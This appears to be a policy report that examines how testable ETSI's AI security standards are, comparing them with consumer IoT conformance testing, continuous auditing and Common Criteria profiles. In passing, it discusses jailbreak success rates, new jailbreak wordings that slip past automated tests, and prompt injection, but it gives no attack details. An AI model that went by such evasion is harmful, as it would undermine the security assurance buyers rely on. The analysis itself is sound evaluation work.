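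A supplier that released the badly failing model would arguably break provision 5.1.2-2, which requires systems to withstand attacks. But the standard doesn't link the two provisions and sets no threshold, so the supplier could claim that withstanding half of the attacks is enough.

Requiring a test but no particular result has some value. A developer has to look for weaknesses before it can fix them, and operators can take precautions against weaknesses they know about. In one example from ETSI's guide, the developer of the fraud detector tells operators that the detector rejects fewer evasion attacks when a payment goes to a seller the customer has used before. An operator could then add checks to those payments. A developer that needed a perfect score to release its system might be tempted to test less thoroughly.

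If a standard sets a threshold before anyone knows which success rate is safe, the number could give buyers false confidence and encourage developers to optimise for the test. This is a good reason to start with threats that can be tested with a clear result, such as the shop's customers seeing one another's orders. It doesn't justify treating a completed test as evidence that a product is secure.

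Requiring the developer to publish its test results in a standard form would be a modest improvement. The form would list the model version, the types of attack, the number of attempts and the number of successes. An evaluator could check the published figures against the test records and repeat a sample of the attacks. Buyers could then compare products, although the standard would not set a pass mark.

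### Elastic words

Many provisions contain words that organisations can interpret to suit themselves, such as "regularly". ETSI's guide defines "regularly" as a frequency that depends on risk and operational requirements, from continuous, daily or weekly for high-risk cases to quarterly or annual for lower-risk ones. Each organisation decides how risky its own system is, so one company could review its training every day and another once a year, and both could claim to comply. The definition also applies only within the guide, which is optional.

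The guide quotes the training provision as requiring content that is regularly reviewed and updated "where necessary", but EN 304 223 doesn't include those last two words. Under the guide's wording, a company could review its course, find nothing to change and still comply, whereas EN 304 223, read strictly, requires an update each time. ETSI probably didn't intend this difference, but an evaluator would have to use the text of the standard.

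Some elastic words would be easy to pin down, as these suggestions show:

| Wording | Provision | What a profile could substitute |
|---|---|---|
| "Regularly reviewed and updated" | 5.1.1-1 | A review at least every 12 months, and within 30 days of a new entry in a named list of threats |
| "Accessible" | 5.2.2-4, 5.2.3-2.2, 5.2.3-4, 5.3.1-1, 5.3.1-2, 5.3.1-2.2 | Conformance with WCAG 2.1, a standard for making web content usable by people with disabilities |
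| "Securely delete" | 5.5.1-2 | Deletion by a method in NIST's guideline on wiping storage media |
| "Proportionate protections" | 5.2.1-4.2 | Named protections for confidential weights, such as encryption in storage with a specified algorithm |
| "In line with their corporate risk tolerance" | 5.1.3-1.3 | A minimum set of controls that applies whatever the company's tolerance |

ETSI's guide already uses WCAG 2.1 in its examples of notices about model updates and lists NIST's guideline among its references. It also suggests giving users at least a month's notice of an update, while the standard requires only that they be told beforehand. A technical community could turn many of these examples into requirements without much research.

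The reference to corporate risk tolerance is the most damaging item in the table. Operators must apply controls to the risks they identify, but they can choose those controls based on cost and how much risk the company accepts. A company that accepts a lot of risk can therefore comply with very few controls. This is normal in risk management, where a company mostly risks its own money, but it doesn't work in a protection profile, which sets the same minimum for every product.

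Flexibility is useful when systems differ as much as a council's chatbot and a bank's fraud detector. A profile can provide it through an assignment with limits, such as "reviewed at least every [assignment: period of no more than 12 months]". The supplier of a high-risk system could specify weekly reviews, and the evaluator would then check for weekly reviews.

ETSI's guide doesn't resolve these questions because it excludes advice on verifying conformity. ETSI has a separate specification for that, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK.

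### Whether assurance requirements cover the duties

A defender of the standard could object that Common Criteria also evaluates how developers work, through its assurance requirements. A standard that is mostly duties and documents might therefore fit into a protection profile if the duties were rewritten as assurance requirements.

This is partly right. NIAP's profile has classes of assurance requirements for development, guidance documentation, life-cycle support, tests and vulnerability assessment. In Common Criteria generally, life-cycle support covers matters such as how a developer controls versions, protects its development site, delivers the product and fixes reported flaws. Several of ETSI's provisions have natural places here:

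- Version control for models and data (5.2.1-2), separate development environments (5.2.2-3) and security patches (5.4.1-1) would fit under life-cycle support.
- The record of the system's design (5.2.4-1) would fit under development.
- Instructions on using and configuring the system (5.3.1-2) would fit under guidance documentation.
- The developer's own security tests (5.2.5-1) would fit under tests.

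The main obstacle is that many duties don't belong to the developer. Going by the first "shall" or "should" again, only ten of the 37 duties fall on developers alone. The rest fall wholly or partly on operators, data custodians or organisations in general. A laboratory could examine the developer's share of a joint duty, such as analysing threats, but it can't certify that every future operator will read the system's logs or deploy it carefully. A protection profile would turn these duties, and much of NSA's advice to deployers, into assumptions.

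Staff training doesn't fit well either, even when the staff work for the developer, because Common Criteria excludes administrative measures. An evaluator might look at how the developer reviews changes to the code that filters prompts, but whether the whole company has attended a course on AI threats is too remote from the product.

Assurance requirements also support claims about what a product does, but cannot replace those claims. A laboratory could confirm that a developer controls its versions carefully, documents its data and repairs flaws quickly, but it would still need a functional requirement to decide whether the chatbot may reveal another customer's orders. NIAP's profile concentrates on functional requirements, while EN 304 223 has the opposite emphasis. Moving EN 304 223's duties into assurance classes would therefore leave a profile with a long list of evidence to collect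 and only a few security functions for it to support.

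## How conformity is tested for consumer devices and for AI systems

The UK government and ETSI had turned a voluntary code into a European Standard once before, for internet-connected consumer devices. ETSI then wrote a test specification for that standard, which sets out what a laboratory should do for each provision. It planned a similar document for EN 304 223, so the device tests are a good guide to what an assessment of AI systems might involve.

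### From a UK code to a device standard

In October 2018 the UK government published a code of practice for the consumer "internet of things", everyday objects with a network connection, such as cameras, door locks and washing machines. Two years earlier, the Mirai malware had taken over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying a short list of factory passwords, and its operators had used the devices to knock large websites offline. The first three of the code's 13 guidelines called for no default passwords, a public way to report vulnerabilities, and software updates. The government put these first because it expected them to bring the largest benefits in the short term.

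ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 103 645, in February 2019 and into a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The AI code later became a technical specification and then a European Standard in about half the time.

EN 303 645 covers a very wide range of products, including baby monitors, smoke detectors, smart speakers, health trackers and fridges (ETSI, 2021). Its 2020 edition contains 33 requirements and 35 recommendations. The standard has much in common with EN 304 223, but only EN 303 645 requires a supplier to record a justification for every recommendation that it considers inapplicable or doesn't follow. A buyer can therefore ask what the supplier left out and why.

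The two standards may also have had different kinds of contributors. This could matter because people who expect to test products against a standard tend to notice requirements that can't be tested. ETSI names testing institutes among the groups that developed EN 303 645. *A world first* (2026), an ETSI magazine article about the AI standard, lists contributors including government departments, industry, academics and several standards bodies, but no testing institutes. Some members of the AI committee may well run laboratories, though.

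### How a laboratory tests a device

ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020), a draft of the test specification TS 103 701, already had the main elements of the method: a device under test, an organisation that supplies it, a laboratory that tests it, and two sets of forms for the supplier to fill in. ETSI announced the finished specification in October 2021. Suppliers can use it to assess their own devices, and organisations that buy devices can use it for in-house tests, so the laboratory doesn't have to be independent.

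The assessment goes as follows:

1. The supplier identifies the device, including its model and software version, and the services it depends on, such as a phone app.
2. The supplier completes an implementation conformance statement (ICS). This is a table with a row for each provision, where the supplier states whether the device meets the provision, doesn't meet it, or falls outside it.
3. The supplier provides "implementation extra information for testing" (IXIT). These forms describe how the device works, for example how users log in, how updates arrive and which network services are running.
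4. The laboratory checks that the statement makes sense for this device and works out which tests apply.
5. The laboratory carries out the test cases for each provision that the supplier claims to meet, including any recommendations.
6. Each test case ends in a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. The laboratory uses "inconclusive" when it can't decide, perhaps because the supplier's description leaves something out. A provision passes only if all its test cases pass.

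Test cases are either conceptual or functional. In a conceptual test, the laboratory reads the supplier's description and decides whether a device built that way would meet the provision. In a functional test, the laboratory examines the device to see whether it matches the description and behaves as the provision requires. Common Criteria makes much the same distinction between whether security controls are sufficient and whether they are correct.

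The December 2020 draft has 39 test cases for 24 provisions under the standard's first three headings, which cover passwords, vulnerability reports and updates. Fifteen provisions have two test cases each, and nine have one. Test cases for the AI standard would have to cover 72 provisions.

The specification also lets the laboratory use evidence from elsewhere, such as an existing certificate for a component. This saves money, but the laboratory must check that the certificate covers the same version of the component and the function that the device relies on.

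### One provision from claim to verdict

Provision 5.1-1 of EN 303 645 addresses the weakness that Mirai exploited. It requires any password a device uses to be unique to that device or chosen by the user, except while the device is in its factory state.

Suppose a smart camera has two logins. The owner picks a password for the first during setup. The second is for repairs, and the factory prints its password on a sticker. The supplier ticks provision 5.1-1 in the conformance statement. The supplier also describes both logins in the extra information and states there that a random generator produces a new repair password for each camera.

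The conceptual test is quick and doesn't require switching on the camera. A password meets the provision if the owner chooses it or if a good random generator produces one for each camera. If the supplier had written that the factory derives the repair password from the model name, the camera would fail this test, because every camera of that model would have the same repair password.

In the functional test, the laboratory scans the camera's network connections for password logins that the supplier didn't declare, such as forgotten maintenance logins, which are a common problem in cheap devices. If the scan finds an undeclared login, the camera fails because the supplier's description was incomplete. The laboratory also sets up the camera as an owner would and confirms that the camera requires a new password. Finally, the laboratory checks whether the repair password fits the supplier's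 account of how the factory generates these passwords.

A laboratory can't show that each camera's password is unique by examining a few cameras, because uniqueness depends on how the factory generates passwords for the whole production run. The verdict therefore depends on the supplier's description of that process being true. The functional test can catch some false descriptions, but not all.

Provision 5.1-1 is also narrow. A factory that numbered its passwords "camera0001", "camera0002" and so on would meet it, since no two cameras would share a password. Provision 5.1-2 covers this case by requiring the factory to generate passwords in a way that reduces the risk of automated attacks. NIAP's profile for application software is stricter about default passwords, requiring users to replace them before doing anything else with the application.

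### Labels, laws and product-specific additions

ETSI said in 2021 that it needed a test specification because public and private organisations were developing certification and labelling schemes for devices. It also said that fitness watches, robot vacuum cleaners and dishwashers were already compliant. A finished common test method was not yet widely available, so some suppliers and laboratories had presumably used their own.

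Several countries have labels that draw on the standard, but the amount of testing behind them varies widely. Finland launched one in November 2019, and Singapore launched a four-level scheme in October 2020. Singapore relies on the developer's declaration at the lower two levels and has a laboratory examine the device at the upper two. At the highest level, the laboratory also tries to break into the device. Germany's label rests on the manufacturer's declaration, which the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) checks for plausibility. The BSI can also inspect products later.

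Parliament made only a small part of the UK's code legally binding. Since April 2024, manufacturers selling connected consumer products in the UK have had to avoid universal default passwords, publish a way to report security problems, and state how long they will provide security updates. An official can check these duties with a web browser and a sample of the product. Manufacturers issue a statement of compliance and don't need laboratory testing. The law sets no minimum period for updates, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a short one.

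The BSI found EN 303 645 and TS 103 701 too generic to assess devices against without additions, so it issued TR-03173, a technical guideline that amends the method for conformity assessments. Laboratories have reason to want such additions. For instance, EN 303 645 requires "best practice cryptography", which it defines as cryptography that suits the use and has no known feasible attack. Experts could disagree about whether an ageing algorithm still qualifies.

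The 2020 draft has a clause on amendments by assessment schemes, so ETSI had expected some additions. But ETSI also said in 2021 that the specification would help harmonise evaluation methods. If every country writes its own amendments, a camera could pass in one and fail in another, which is the problem the specification was meant to solve. Even a standard with its own test specification may therefore not give laboratories a complete shared method.

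ETSI has also adapted the general provisions to narrower groups of products, with one specification for home gateways, the boxes that connect a household to the internet, and another for voice-controlled devices such as smart speakers. These specifications can include requirements that would be irrelevant to a fridge, such as firewall rules.

Device security started with one broad baseline, and the detailed requirements have mostly come from documents about particular products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software products, has pushed this further. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August 2026 ETSI began the approval process for 17 standards to support the Act. ETSI organised them by product category, with separate standards for browsers, password managers and routers, for example.

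AI has a partial parallel in ETSI's planned report on generative AI, TR 104 159. According to ETSI, the report will apply the principles of EN 304 223 to generative AI and be "more prescriptive" where necessary. The committee's web page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, lists what appears to be the same report under the title *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI*. However, its topics include deepfakes, misinformation and copyright, which are mostly harms that AI can cause, whereas a home gateway specification deals with attacks on home gateways. A report is also a weaker kind of document than a technical specification, because ETSI uses reports for explanation and advice.

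### The assessment specification for AI

ETSI refers readers to TS 104 216 for assessing conformity with EN 304 223. It says the specification "provides guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems", but according to techUK, it was still in development in mid-January 2026.

In its May 2026 magazine article, ETSI presented the standard and the guide to businesses but didn't mention TS 104 216, which may mean the specification wasn't ready to promote. ETSI announced the test specification for the device standard 16 months after publishing that standard. At that pace, it would announce the AI equivalent around April 2027.

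The title of TS 104 216, "Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)", closely resembles that of the device specification, so ETSI may be planning a similar method, with a statement from the supplier and test cases for each provision. But the word "guidance" leaves it unclear how strictly assessors would have to follow it.

Officials have been more optimistic about testing than the text of the standard justifies. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post from the UK's technology department, Hall says the standard turns secure design principles into "clear, testable requirements". That is true of a few provisions, such as the one on publishing hashes of model files, but not of the one that lets operators choose controls according to their own risk tolerance.

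Hall also lists conformity assessment, alongside training and workshops, as a way to increase adoption "without unnecessary burden". She expects the standard to make it easier for organisations to produce evidence for audits. Assessment can help adoption, as the device labels did, but its burden and its value both come largely from the tests. A buyer won't learn much about an AI product from an easy assessment that only confirms that documents exist.

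ETSI's article goes further and says that the standard's protections "ensure robust assurance across the AI supply chain". A list of requirements can't provide assurance without a way to check that they are met.

### Continuous auditing

Even a good test specification doesn't account for changes to an AI system after assessment. ETSI TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), addresses this problem. A different ETSI committee, which works on testing methods, wrote it, and it doesn't cite EN 304 223. The method covers accuracy, robustness, unwanted bias, accountability and privacy as well as security, and the requirements can come from laws, standards, company policies or customers. An organisation could therefore use it to check parts of EN 304 223, but would have to work out for itself how the method applies to them.

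The method has six phases. In the table, the last column is an illustration based on the online shop's chatbot.

| Phase | What happens | The shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A0. Scoping | The organisation decides which requirements apply and records them in a conformity specification | Customers must not see one another's orders |
| A1. Operationalisation | It turns the requirements into metrics, thresholds and automated measurements | A program will ask for other customers' orders 200 times every night, and no request may succeed |
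| A2. Evidence gathering and measurement | Software collects data from logs, models and samples | The program sends the requests and stores the answers |
| A3. Analysis | Software compares the results with the thresholds | Three requests succeed, which is a finding |
| A4. Reporting | The system's conformity status changes and a report explains why | The status becomes "not conforming", with links to the three answers |
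| A5. Follow-up | The organisation fixes the problem and the next cycle checks the fix | The shop repairs a permission check, and the next night's requests all fail |

In a traditional audit, auditors interview people, observe work and read documents during a fixed period, then use their judgement to reach findings. ETSI replaces most of this with programmed measurements and thresholds. People instead use their judgement in the second phase, when they decide what to measure and what result is good enough.

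"Continuous" here means in frequent cycles, each started by a trigger. Some triggers are planned, such as a calendar date or a system update. Others are unplanned, such as a drop in performance, a security anomaly or drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling the data it learned from. ETSI's two worked examples are a support-ticket assistant that must not leak personal data and a demand-forecasting system that needs monitoring for drift.

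Stakeholders review the measurement plan at the start, and again only if the system, its data or the requirements change significantly. They see the regular reports much more often. This division is sensible because even many good reports mean little if the plan measures the wrong things.

The reports can then serve three purposes:

- In a self-assessment, the provider reviews its own results and records whether the system conforms.
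- In a third-party assessment, the provider gives an outside body access to the results and evidence, possibly through an automated connection.
- For certification, a certification body audits the report and evidence from either of the other two. ETSI describes a "living certificate", which the body's computers could renew or revoke automatically as new data arrives.

Before using the method, an organisation needs monitoring infrastructure, staff who can translate legal and technical requirements into metrics, an AI training programme, and a named person responsible for each system's risks. A bank probably has most of these already, but a small online shop almost certainly doesn't and would depend on the company that supplied its chatbot.

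ETSI presents the method as a way to meet duties under the EU AI Act, particularly the duty to monitor high-risk systems after they go on the market. It says the Act doesn't require this method, but it expects future standards under the Act to require continuous assessment. There is still time for such standards. The Act applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

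### What continuous auditing can miss

The method assumes, as ETSI states, that people can interpret the chosen requirements consistently and turn them into measurable tests for any type of AI system. This is reasonable for a requirement such as keeping logs, but for a requirement that a system withstand adversarial attacks, devising such tests is the hardest part of the job. TS 104 008 explains how to organise metrics and thresholds, but the organisation still has to find ones that measure security.

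The provider of the AI system normally defines the scope of the assessment, leads the work of choosing metrics, runs the measurements and maintains the equipment. Two providers of similar chatbots could therefore choose different tests, and both could report perfect results every night. A review by stakeholders may catch an obviously weak plan. But ETSI counts anyone with an interest in the system as a stakeholder, and a typical customer can't tell whether 200 test requests are enough.

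In certification, the provider is responsible for the integrity of the evidence it sends, and the certification body is responsible for applying the decision rules correctly. This is another weak point, because a certification body that sees only this evidence has no direct way to notice if the provider leaves out an unfavourable result. A laboratory that tests a camera it bought in a shop doesn't have this problem. The certification body could avoid it by sending some unannounced test requests through the chat window that customers use.

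ETSI calls independence a fundamental requirement, but in a self-assessment the provider is also the auditor. Clear roles and objective data reduce the risk of bias but do not remove it, because the provider chooses which data to collect.

Automated tests also detect only the weaknesses someone thought to test for. If attackers discover a new way to word a jailbreak, the model will keep getting good results on the nightly run until someone adds that wording. Measuring resistance precisely would also take a lot of testing. A provider that changed its model every week and repeated the earlier 58,000-attempt jailbreak test each time would make about three million attempts a year.

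Frequent testing can also produce false alarms. If random variation gives a conforming system a 1% chance of failing each nightly test, it has a 97% chance of failing at least once in a year (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵). A certificate that lapsed after any failure would therefore rarely last a year. If the scheme immediately repeated each failed test and counted only two failures in a row, the chance of a false alarm in a year would fall to about 4%. But a system with a real, intermittent fault could also pass the repeat test, so the scheme would have to balance false alarms against missed faults.

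Continuous auditing still suits controls that should give the same result every time, such as permissions, encryption settings and logs. It would catch an update that accidentally switches one of them off, which an annual audit could miss for eleven months.

### Where the device model carries over

The supplier's two forms would work well for AI. Many provisions in EN 304 223 apply only under certain conditions, and a supplier would have to declare in the conformance statement which ones it considers inapplicable. In the extra information, it could specify details that the wording leaves open, such as which files the provision on hashes covers.

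The device tests also show that a provision about the organisation can be testable. EN 303 645 requires manufacturers to publish a policy on reporting vulnerabilities, with contact details and response timelines. A laboratory can check the manufacturer's website for both. EN 304 223 has a similar provision but specifies only that the policy be "clear and accessible". If ETSI specified the same minimum contents, laboratories could use almost the same test.

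Device makers often update their products after assessment, and EN 303 645 encourages them to. A scheme can handle many of these changes by asking the supplier what it altered and repeating the affected tests. The same approach would work for the ordinary software around an AI model, such as the code that checks whether a customer may see an order.

### Where it breaks down

The camera's supplier can usually tell which functions an update affects, because engineers know which code they changed. Retraining a model, however, can change its behaviour on subjects unrelated to the new data, so there may be no safe way to choose a small set of tests to repeat. The behaviour of the whole system can also change without any action by its supplier, because another company runs the model.

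Responsibility is also simpler for devices, because one manufacturer usually answers for the camera, its app and its cloud service, even if it bought parts from others. EN 304 223 divides duties among several organisations, so an assessment specification for AI would need a rule for combining their conformance statements, or at least for preventing a supplier from presenting one statement as if it covered the whole system.

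The two standards also address different kinds of attack. ETSI designed EN 303 645 to prevent large-scale, common attacks, and a few simple measures stop many of these. A camera with a unique password is safe from malware that tries a fixed list of factory passwords. No comparable measure stops prompt injection, so a laboratory can't simply check that a chatbot has one in place.

Conceptual tests may be the hardest part of the device method to apply to AI systems. They work for devices because an engineer who knows how a factory generates passwords can predict whether two cameras will share one. Even with a detailed description of a language model's training, an expert couldn't predict whether a particular prompt would make it write malware. The laboratory would therefore have to rely on functional tests of the model, where chance, missed attacks and the lack of an agreed pass mark cause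 the most trouble. It could still use both types of test for restrictions that ordinary software enforces outside the model.

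## ETSI's requirements for AI computing platforms

In May 2026 the ETSI committee behind EN 304 223 published requirements for the computers and basic software on which organisations train and run AI models. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), or TS 104 033, is written for the designers of these platforms. Its scope is much narrower than that of a standard for all AI systems, which can't name many technical features because systems such as a chatbot and a fraud detector have few in common.

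The new specification builds on GR SAI 009, a February 2023 report in which ETSI analysed threats to AI platforms and recommended ways to counter them. ETSI turned some of those recommendations into requirements, dropped others and added several new ones.

### Three layers and their general requirements

The specification applies to platforms in data centres and at the network edge, which means close to where the data arises, such as in a factory. Makers of phones and other small devices can adapt it. ETSI divides the platform into three layers:

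- **Hardware:** processors, memory, storage, network cards and AI accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that do the heavy arithmetic of training and inference (using a trained model).
- **Basic software:** the operating system, the accelerators' software libraries, and the virtual machines or containers that let several customers share a machine.
- **Application enabling layer:** frameworks for building models, such as PyTorch, along with development tools and management software.

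The AI application runs on top of these layers and is not part of the platform.

Most of the general requirements would suit almost any server. Designers must disable debugging ports after manufacture, prohibit remote access by accounts with root privilege (full control of the system), and allow access only to authenticated and authorised parties. The platform must use secure boot, in which each stage of the startup software checks the next before running it. It must also protect data in transit, back up its configuration, log events involving AI assets, and prevent unauthorised access to the logs. ETSI recommends, but does not require, intrusion detection, a safe mode for recovery after an attack, and monitoring of the accelerators' temperature and power. Not counting sub-points, this part has ten requirements and seven recommendations.

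### Seven services for AI

The platform also offers services that protect its users' models and data. The last column of the table shows whether ETSI requires or recommends each service as a whole.

| Service | What it does | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Protection in transmission and storage | Keeps models and datasets confidential, and can tie decryption to one particular accelerator | Required |
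| Protection in processing | Runs models in isolated environments | Required |
| Accelerator isolation | Gives each customer sharing a chip a separate portion of its computing power and memory | Required |
| Training recovery | Detects faults and attacks, then resumes the interrupted training | Required |
| Log storage and transfer | Stores AI-related logs and restricts access to them | Required |
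| Inference attack detection | Looks for attempts to fool a model or copy it through queries | Recommended |
| Model bill of materials | Protects records of how a developer built a model | Recommended |

Protection in processing matters because encrypting a model on disk doesn't help once the platform has loaded it into memory. An annex describes one solution, confidential computing, which works as follows:

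1. An administrator requests a protected environment. The management software checks the administrator's permission and whether the machine has enough capacity.
2. A protected area on the host (the main computer) measures its own state and sets up its half of the environment.
3. The accelerator does the same and returns its measurements.
4. The host verifies the measurements. If the security policy calls for encryption, the two sides agree on a key.
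5. The application runs on the host side and sends its data to the accelerator through the protected channel.

Only the owner can then access the environment. Even the root administrator of the platform's operating system can't, which is valuable to a company that runs its model on rented servers. But the annex is informative, which means it isn't binding. The requirement itself calls only for "secure and isolated environments", so a supplier could claim to meet it without keeping administrators out.

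A model's bill of materials lists what went into the model, such as the training data and any existing model the developer started from. The developer sends these details to the platform, which computes a hash or signature and returns a proof. An investigator can later use the proof to confirm that nobody has altered the record. The proof doesn't show that the record was true, because the platform will issue one for whatever the developer sends. ETSI leaves the format of the proof for later standardisation. It also warns that a detailed list can help attackers, and suggests restricting access to the sensitive entries.

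### A clear product type with a blurred edge

The specification nearly passes the first of the six tests, which is to have a defined product type. It clearly covers a GPU server in a data centre and not a chatbot. China's information security standards committee also treats these platforms as a distinct subject and issued a framework for them in August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing*.

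The boundary of a platform is harder to identify. ETSI allows the hardware to be a single server or a whole cluster. In its 2023 report, ETSI called the application enabling layer optional, but an annex to the specification places the modules for encryption, log protection and training recovery there. One company also rarely makes all three layers, so a server manufacturer might need evidence from a chip designer and an operating system vendor.

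NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), which covers servers, laptops and tablets, has a simpler boundary. The product includes the hardware and firmware but not the operating system. NIAP has separate profiles for operating systems and virtualisation.

### Threats without assumptions

For the security problem, the specification adopts the threat analysis from GR SAI 009 "without change". That report lists 16 threats to the platform and 21 to the assets on it, many of them close to the Common Criteria form. In one, an attacker reads a model's parameters from memory, and the provider loses intellectual property that was expensive to create. But the attacker in the asset table is always "the threat agent", who could be a stranger on the internet or an employee of the data centre.

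The tables also don't support everything that ETSI bases on them. ETSI presents all seven services as the result of this analysis, but neither table includes the threats of fooling a model with crafted inputs or copying it through queries. In March 2026, ETSI added a recommendation to isolate prompts from other data to prevent injection attacks during a model's reasoning. The closest threat in the tables is a general one about injection attacks and buffer overflows through exposed interfaces.

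The specification lists no assumptions about the environment, while NIAP's profile lists nine. For example, NIAP assumes that administrators are trustworthy and that nobody tampers with the hardware before delivery. In 2023, ETSI did exclude methods of dealing with physical destruction and with an attacker who takes complete control through physical means or social engineering. But it put this exclusion outside the threat tables and didn't repeat it in the specification, so a designer can't be sure whether a platform has to withstand a fire.

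The most serious omission is an assumption about whether administrators can be trusted. Ordinary access controls may be enough to protect a customer's model if the platform's administrators are honest, but if they might be the attackers, the platform needs something like confidential computing, which is much harder to build. A designer and a customer could easily make different assumptions about this, and the customer would find out only after a theft.

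### Firm on root access, soft on the model

The results are mixed on the third test, whether an evaluator could reach a verdict on the requirements. Unlike most provisions of EN 304 223, most of the general requirements concern something an evaluator could examine on the platform. For example, an evaluator could check the ban on remote root access by trying to log in as root through every network interface with the correct password. The platform would pass if every attempt failed.

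Even this requirement has a gap, because it's unclear whether remote access by "an account with root privilege" includes logging in under an ordinary name and then switching to root. If it does, nobody could fully administer the platform remotely, which would be impractical in a large data centre. NIAP's profile allows remote administration but requires a trusted communication path for it.

ETSI made its rule on physical ports stricter but worse. In 2023, it recommended either disabling interfaces such as JTAG, a port for testing circuit boards, or controlling access to them. The specification requires both. External physical interfaces "shall be disabled after manufacture", and only authorised users shall have access through the physical interface. Taken literally, the first requirement would mean disabling the network sockets too, which would leave no interfaces for the second to apply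 to. ETSI presumably meant only debugging ports.

NIAP addresses the same risk with a detailed test. Vendors can leave out debugging features, restrict access to them or limit what they can do. The evaluator connects to each port, runs every documented command for reading data, and confirms that the output contains no user data, security data or firmware instructions. The evaluator then runs the documented commands for writing data and confirms that attempts to alter any of these fail. The evaluator also checks public documents, including reverse engineers' findings, for ports that the vendor didn't mention.

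ETSI sometimes makes odd choices about what to require and what only to recommend. It requires a platform to verify its own startup software, but only recommends that the platform support checking a model's integrity before inference. The threats that the specification adopts include an attacker altering a stored model, altering a model in memory and inserting a fake one. A platform could meet every requirement and still load the altered or fake model.

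One explanation is that the model belongs to the customer, and the platform can't recognise the right version by itself. But EN 304 223 requires developers to release hashes of the model components they share, so the platform would often have hashes to check against. A conditional requirement would work well here. If the customer supplied a signed list of hashes, the platform would have to refuse any model that didn't match. An evaluator could test this by changing one byte of a model file and trying to load it. The check wouldn't catch changes made in memory after loading, which would need a different control.

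The accelerator isolation requirements have the opposite problem, because their wording is firm but their status is doubtful. Each customer must have exclusive use of its share of a chip and must not exceed its quota, but both requirements appear under the label "EXAMPLE 1". Examples normally illustrate a rule, so a supplier could argue that these requirements aren't binding. They are worth keeping because NIAP's profile puts direct attacks between customers out of scope. They would also be fairly easy to test, for instance by having one customer fill its share of the accelerator's memory with a known pattern and another search for it.

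The platform has to restore training to the point at which the abnormality occurred, which taken literally allows no lost work. In its 2023 report, ETSI defined a more practical measure, the longest acceptable time since the last recovery point. The specification needs to set a value for this measure but doesn't. Restoring the latest state could also preserve an attacker's changes if the attack began before the platform detected it.

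### Rationale, conformance and evaluation

The 2023 report does better than the specification on the fourth test, which requires a link between threats and requirements. After nearly every group of general recommendations, ETSI listed the numbered threats that the group reduces. Each threat to the platform appears at least once, apart from the two ETSI excluded. Some of the links are weak. For instance, ETSI claims that access controls on the platform's interfaces significantly reduce the risk of someone stealing a disk. ETSI also didn't link particular services by number to the 21 threats to AI assets.

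The specification does not link threats to requirements. ETSI also dropped a group of recommendations on hardening, which included fixing known high-risk vulnerabilities. That was the only group it had linked to attackers who exploit known vulnerabilities. Two other threats involve an attacker who recovers a model or dataset that was not properly erased, but the specification has no separate requirement on erasure. Encryption would make the recovered data less useful to the attacker, but only if the keys stay safe. A table matching threats to requirements would have revealed both gaps.

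ETSI may have expected its consumer device standard, EN 303 645, to fill some of these gaps, because it covers software updates and the deletion of user data. The specification states that the device standard's baseline requirements apply to AI platforms, but lists the standard among references that are "not required for conformance". One table marks the section on default passwords as not applicable, but an annex reproduces the device standard's checklist, in which the main password provisions are mandatory for any device that uses passwords. The checklist still refers to "the consumer IoT device", and its columns for support and details are empty, so a designer has to guess which provisions apply to a server.

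The specification fails the fifth test because it has no conformance rule establishing what a supplier must claim or how to justify an omission. The security requirements apply both in data centres and at the edge unless ETSI specifies otherwise, but it isn't always clear when ETSI has done so. For example, the main text requires the log service on every platform, but a note adds that it "should be a requirement" in data centres. NIAP requires exact conformance and handles differences between settings with six use cases. A server in a physically secure data centre must meet extra requirements for auditing and administrator authentication, and one with enhanced security needs physical protections as well.

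The platform specification also fails the sixth test because it contains no evaluation steps. ETSI plans a separate specification for assessing conformity, but it covers EN 304 223 instead. An annex to the platform specification describes 15 connections between security components, but ETSI calls them "not testable" and advisory. In March 2026, it also changed "shall" to "should" throughout that annex. When ETSI (2026) announced the specification in June, it described the requirements as mandatory and the components as recommended. This division is sensible because a protection profile also leaves the technical solution to the developer, but the laboratory still needs a way to check the result.

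### Mapping EN 304 223 to the platform

Annex F of the platform specification links it to 19 of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223, the general AI standard. Fourteen of these provisions correspond to particular clauses of the specification. The other five, all on deployment, share a note that the whole specification applies to a deployed system. The table includes assessments of six of the links.

| Provision of EN 304 223 | Counterpart on the platform | Fit |
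|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2-3: separate development environments | Access control and accelerator isolation | Good, because the platform can enforce the separation |
| 5.2.1-4: protect sensitive data against unauthorised access | Protection of AI assets in transmission, storage and processing | Good |
| 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | Secure audit | Partial, because the clause requires events about AI assets but not, for example, logins |
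| 5.1.2-2: withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failure | Secure response, resilience, training recovery and inference attack detection | Partial, because ETSI requires only training recovery |
| 5.2.1-4.1: check and sanitise data and inputs | Protection of AI assets in transmission, storage and processing | Poor, because poisoned data is still poisoned after encryption |
| 5.5.1-1: dispose of data and models securely when transferring them | Model bill of materials | Poor, because a record may help to trace a model but doesn't delete it |

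Six of the 13 principles have no entry: awareness of threats, risk management, human responsibility, documentation, testing, and updates. Most of these omissions are reasonable, since a server can't train staff or assess a company's risks. Updates are an exception, because a platform's firmware and drivers need security patches as much as any other software.

Two provisions are missing even though the platform has features that would support them. Provision 5.2.1-4.2 requires developers to protect confidential model weights, and protecting them is one of the main purposes of the platform's encryption service. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires the hashes that a platform would need to check a model before loading it.

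ETSI drafted the annex late, which may explain the gaps. It added the mapping in January 2026, the entries on end of life in March, and those on deployment in April, a month before publication. The annex is officially normative, but in all 14 specific links the platform only "should comply" with the relevant clause, even where that clause contains a "shall". ETSI's announcement that the requirements align with all five phases of EN 304 223 therefore overstates how closely they align.

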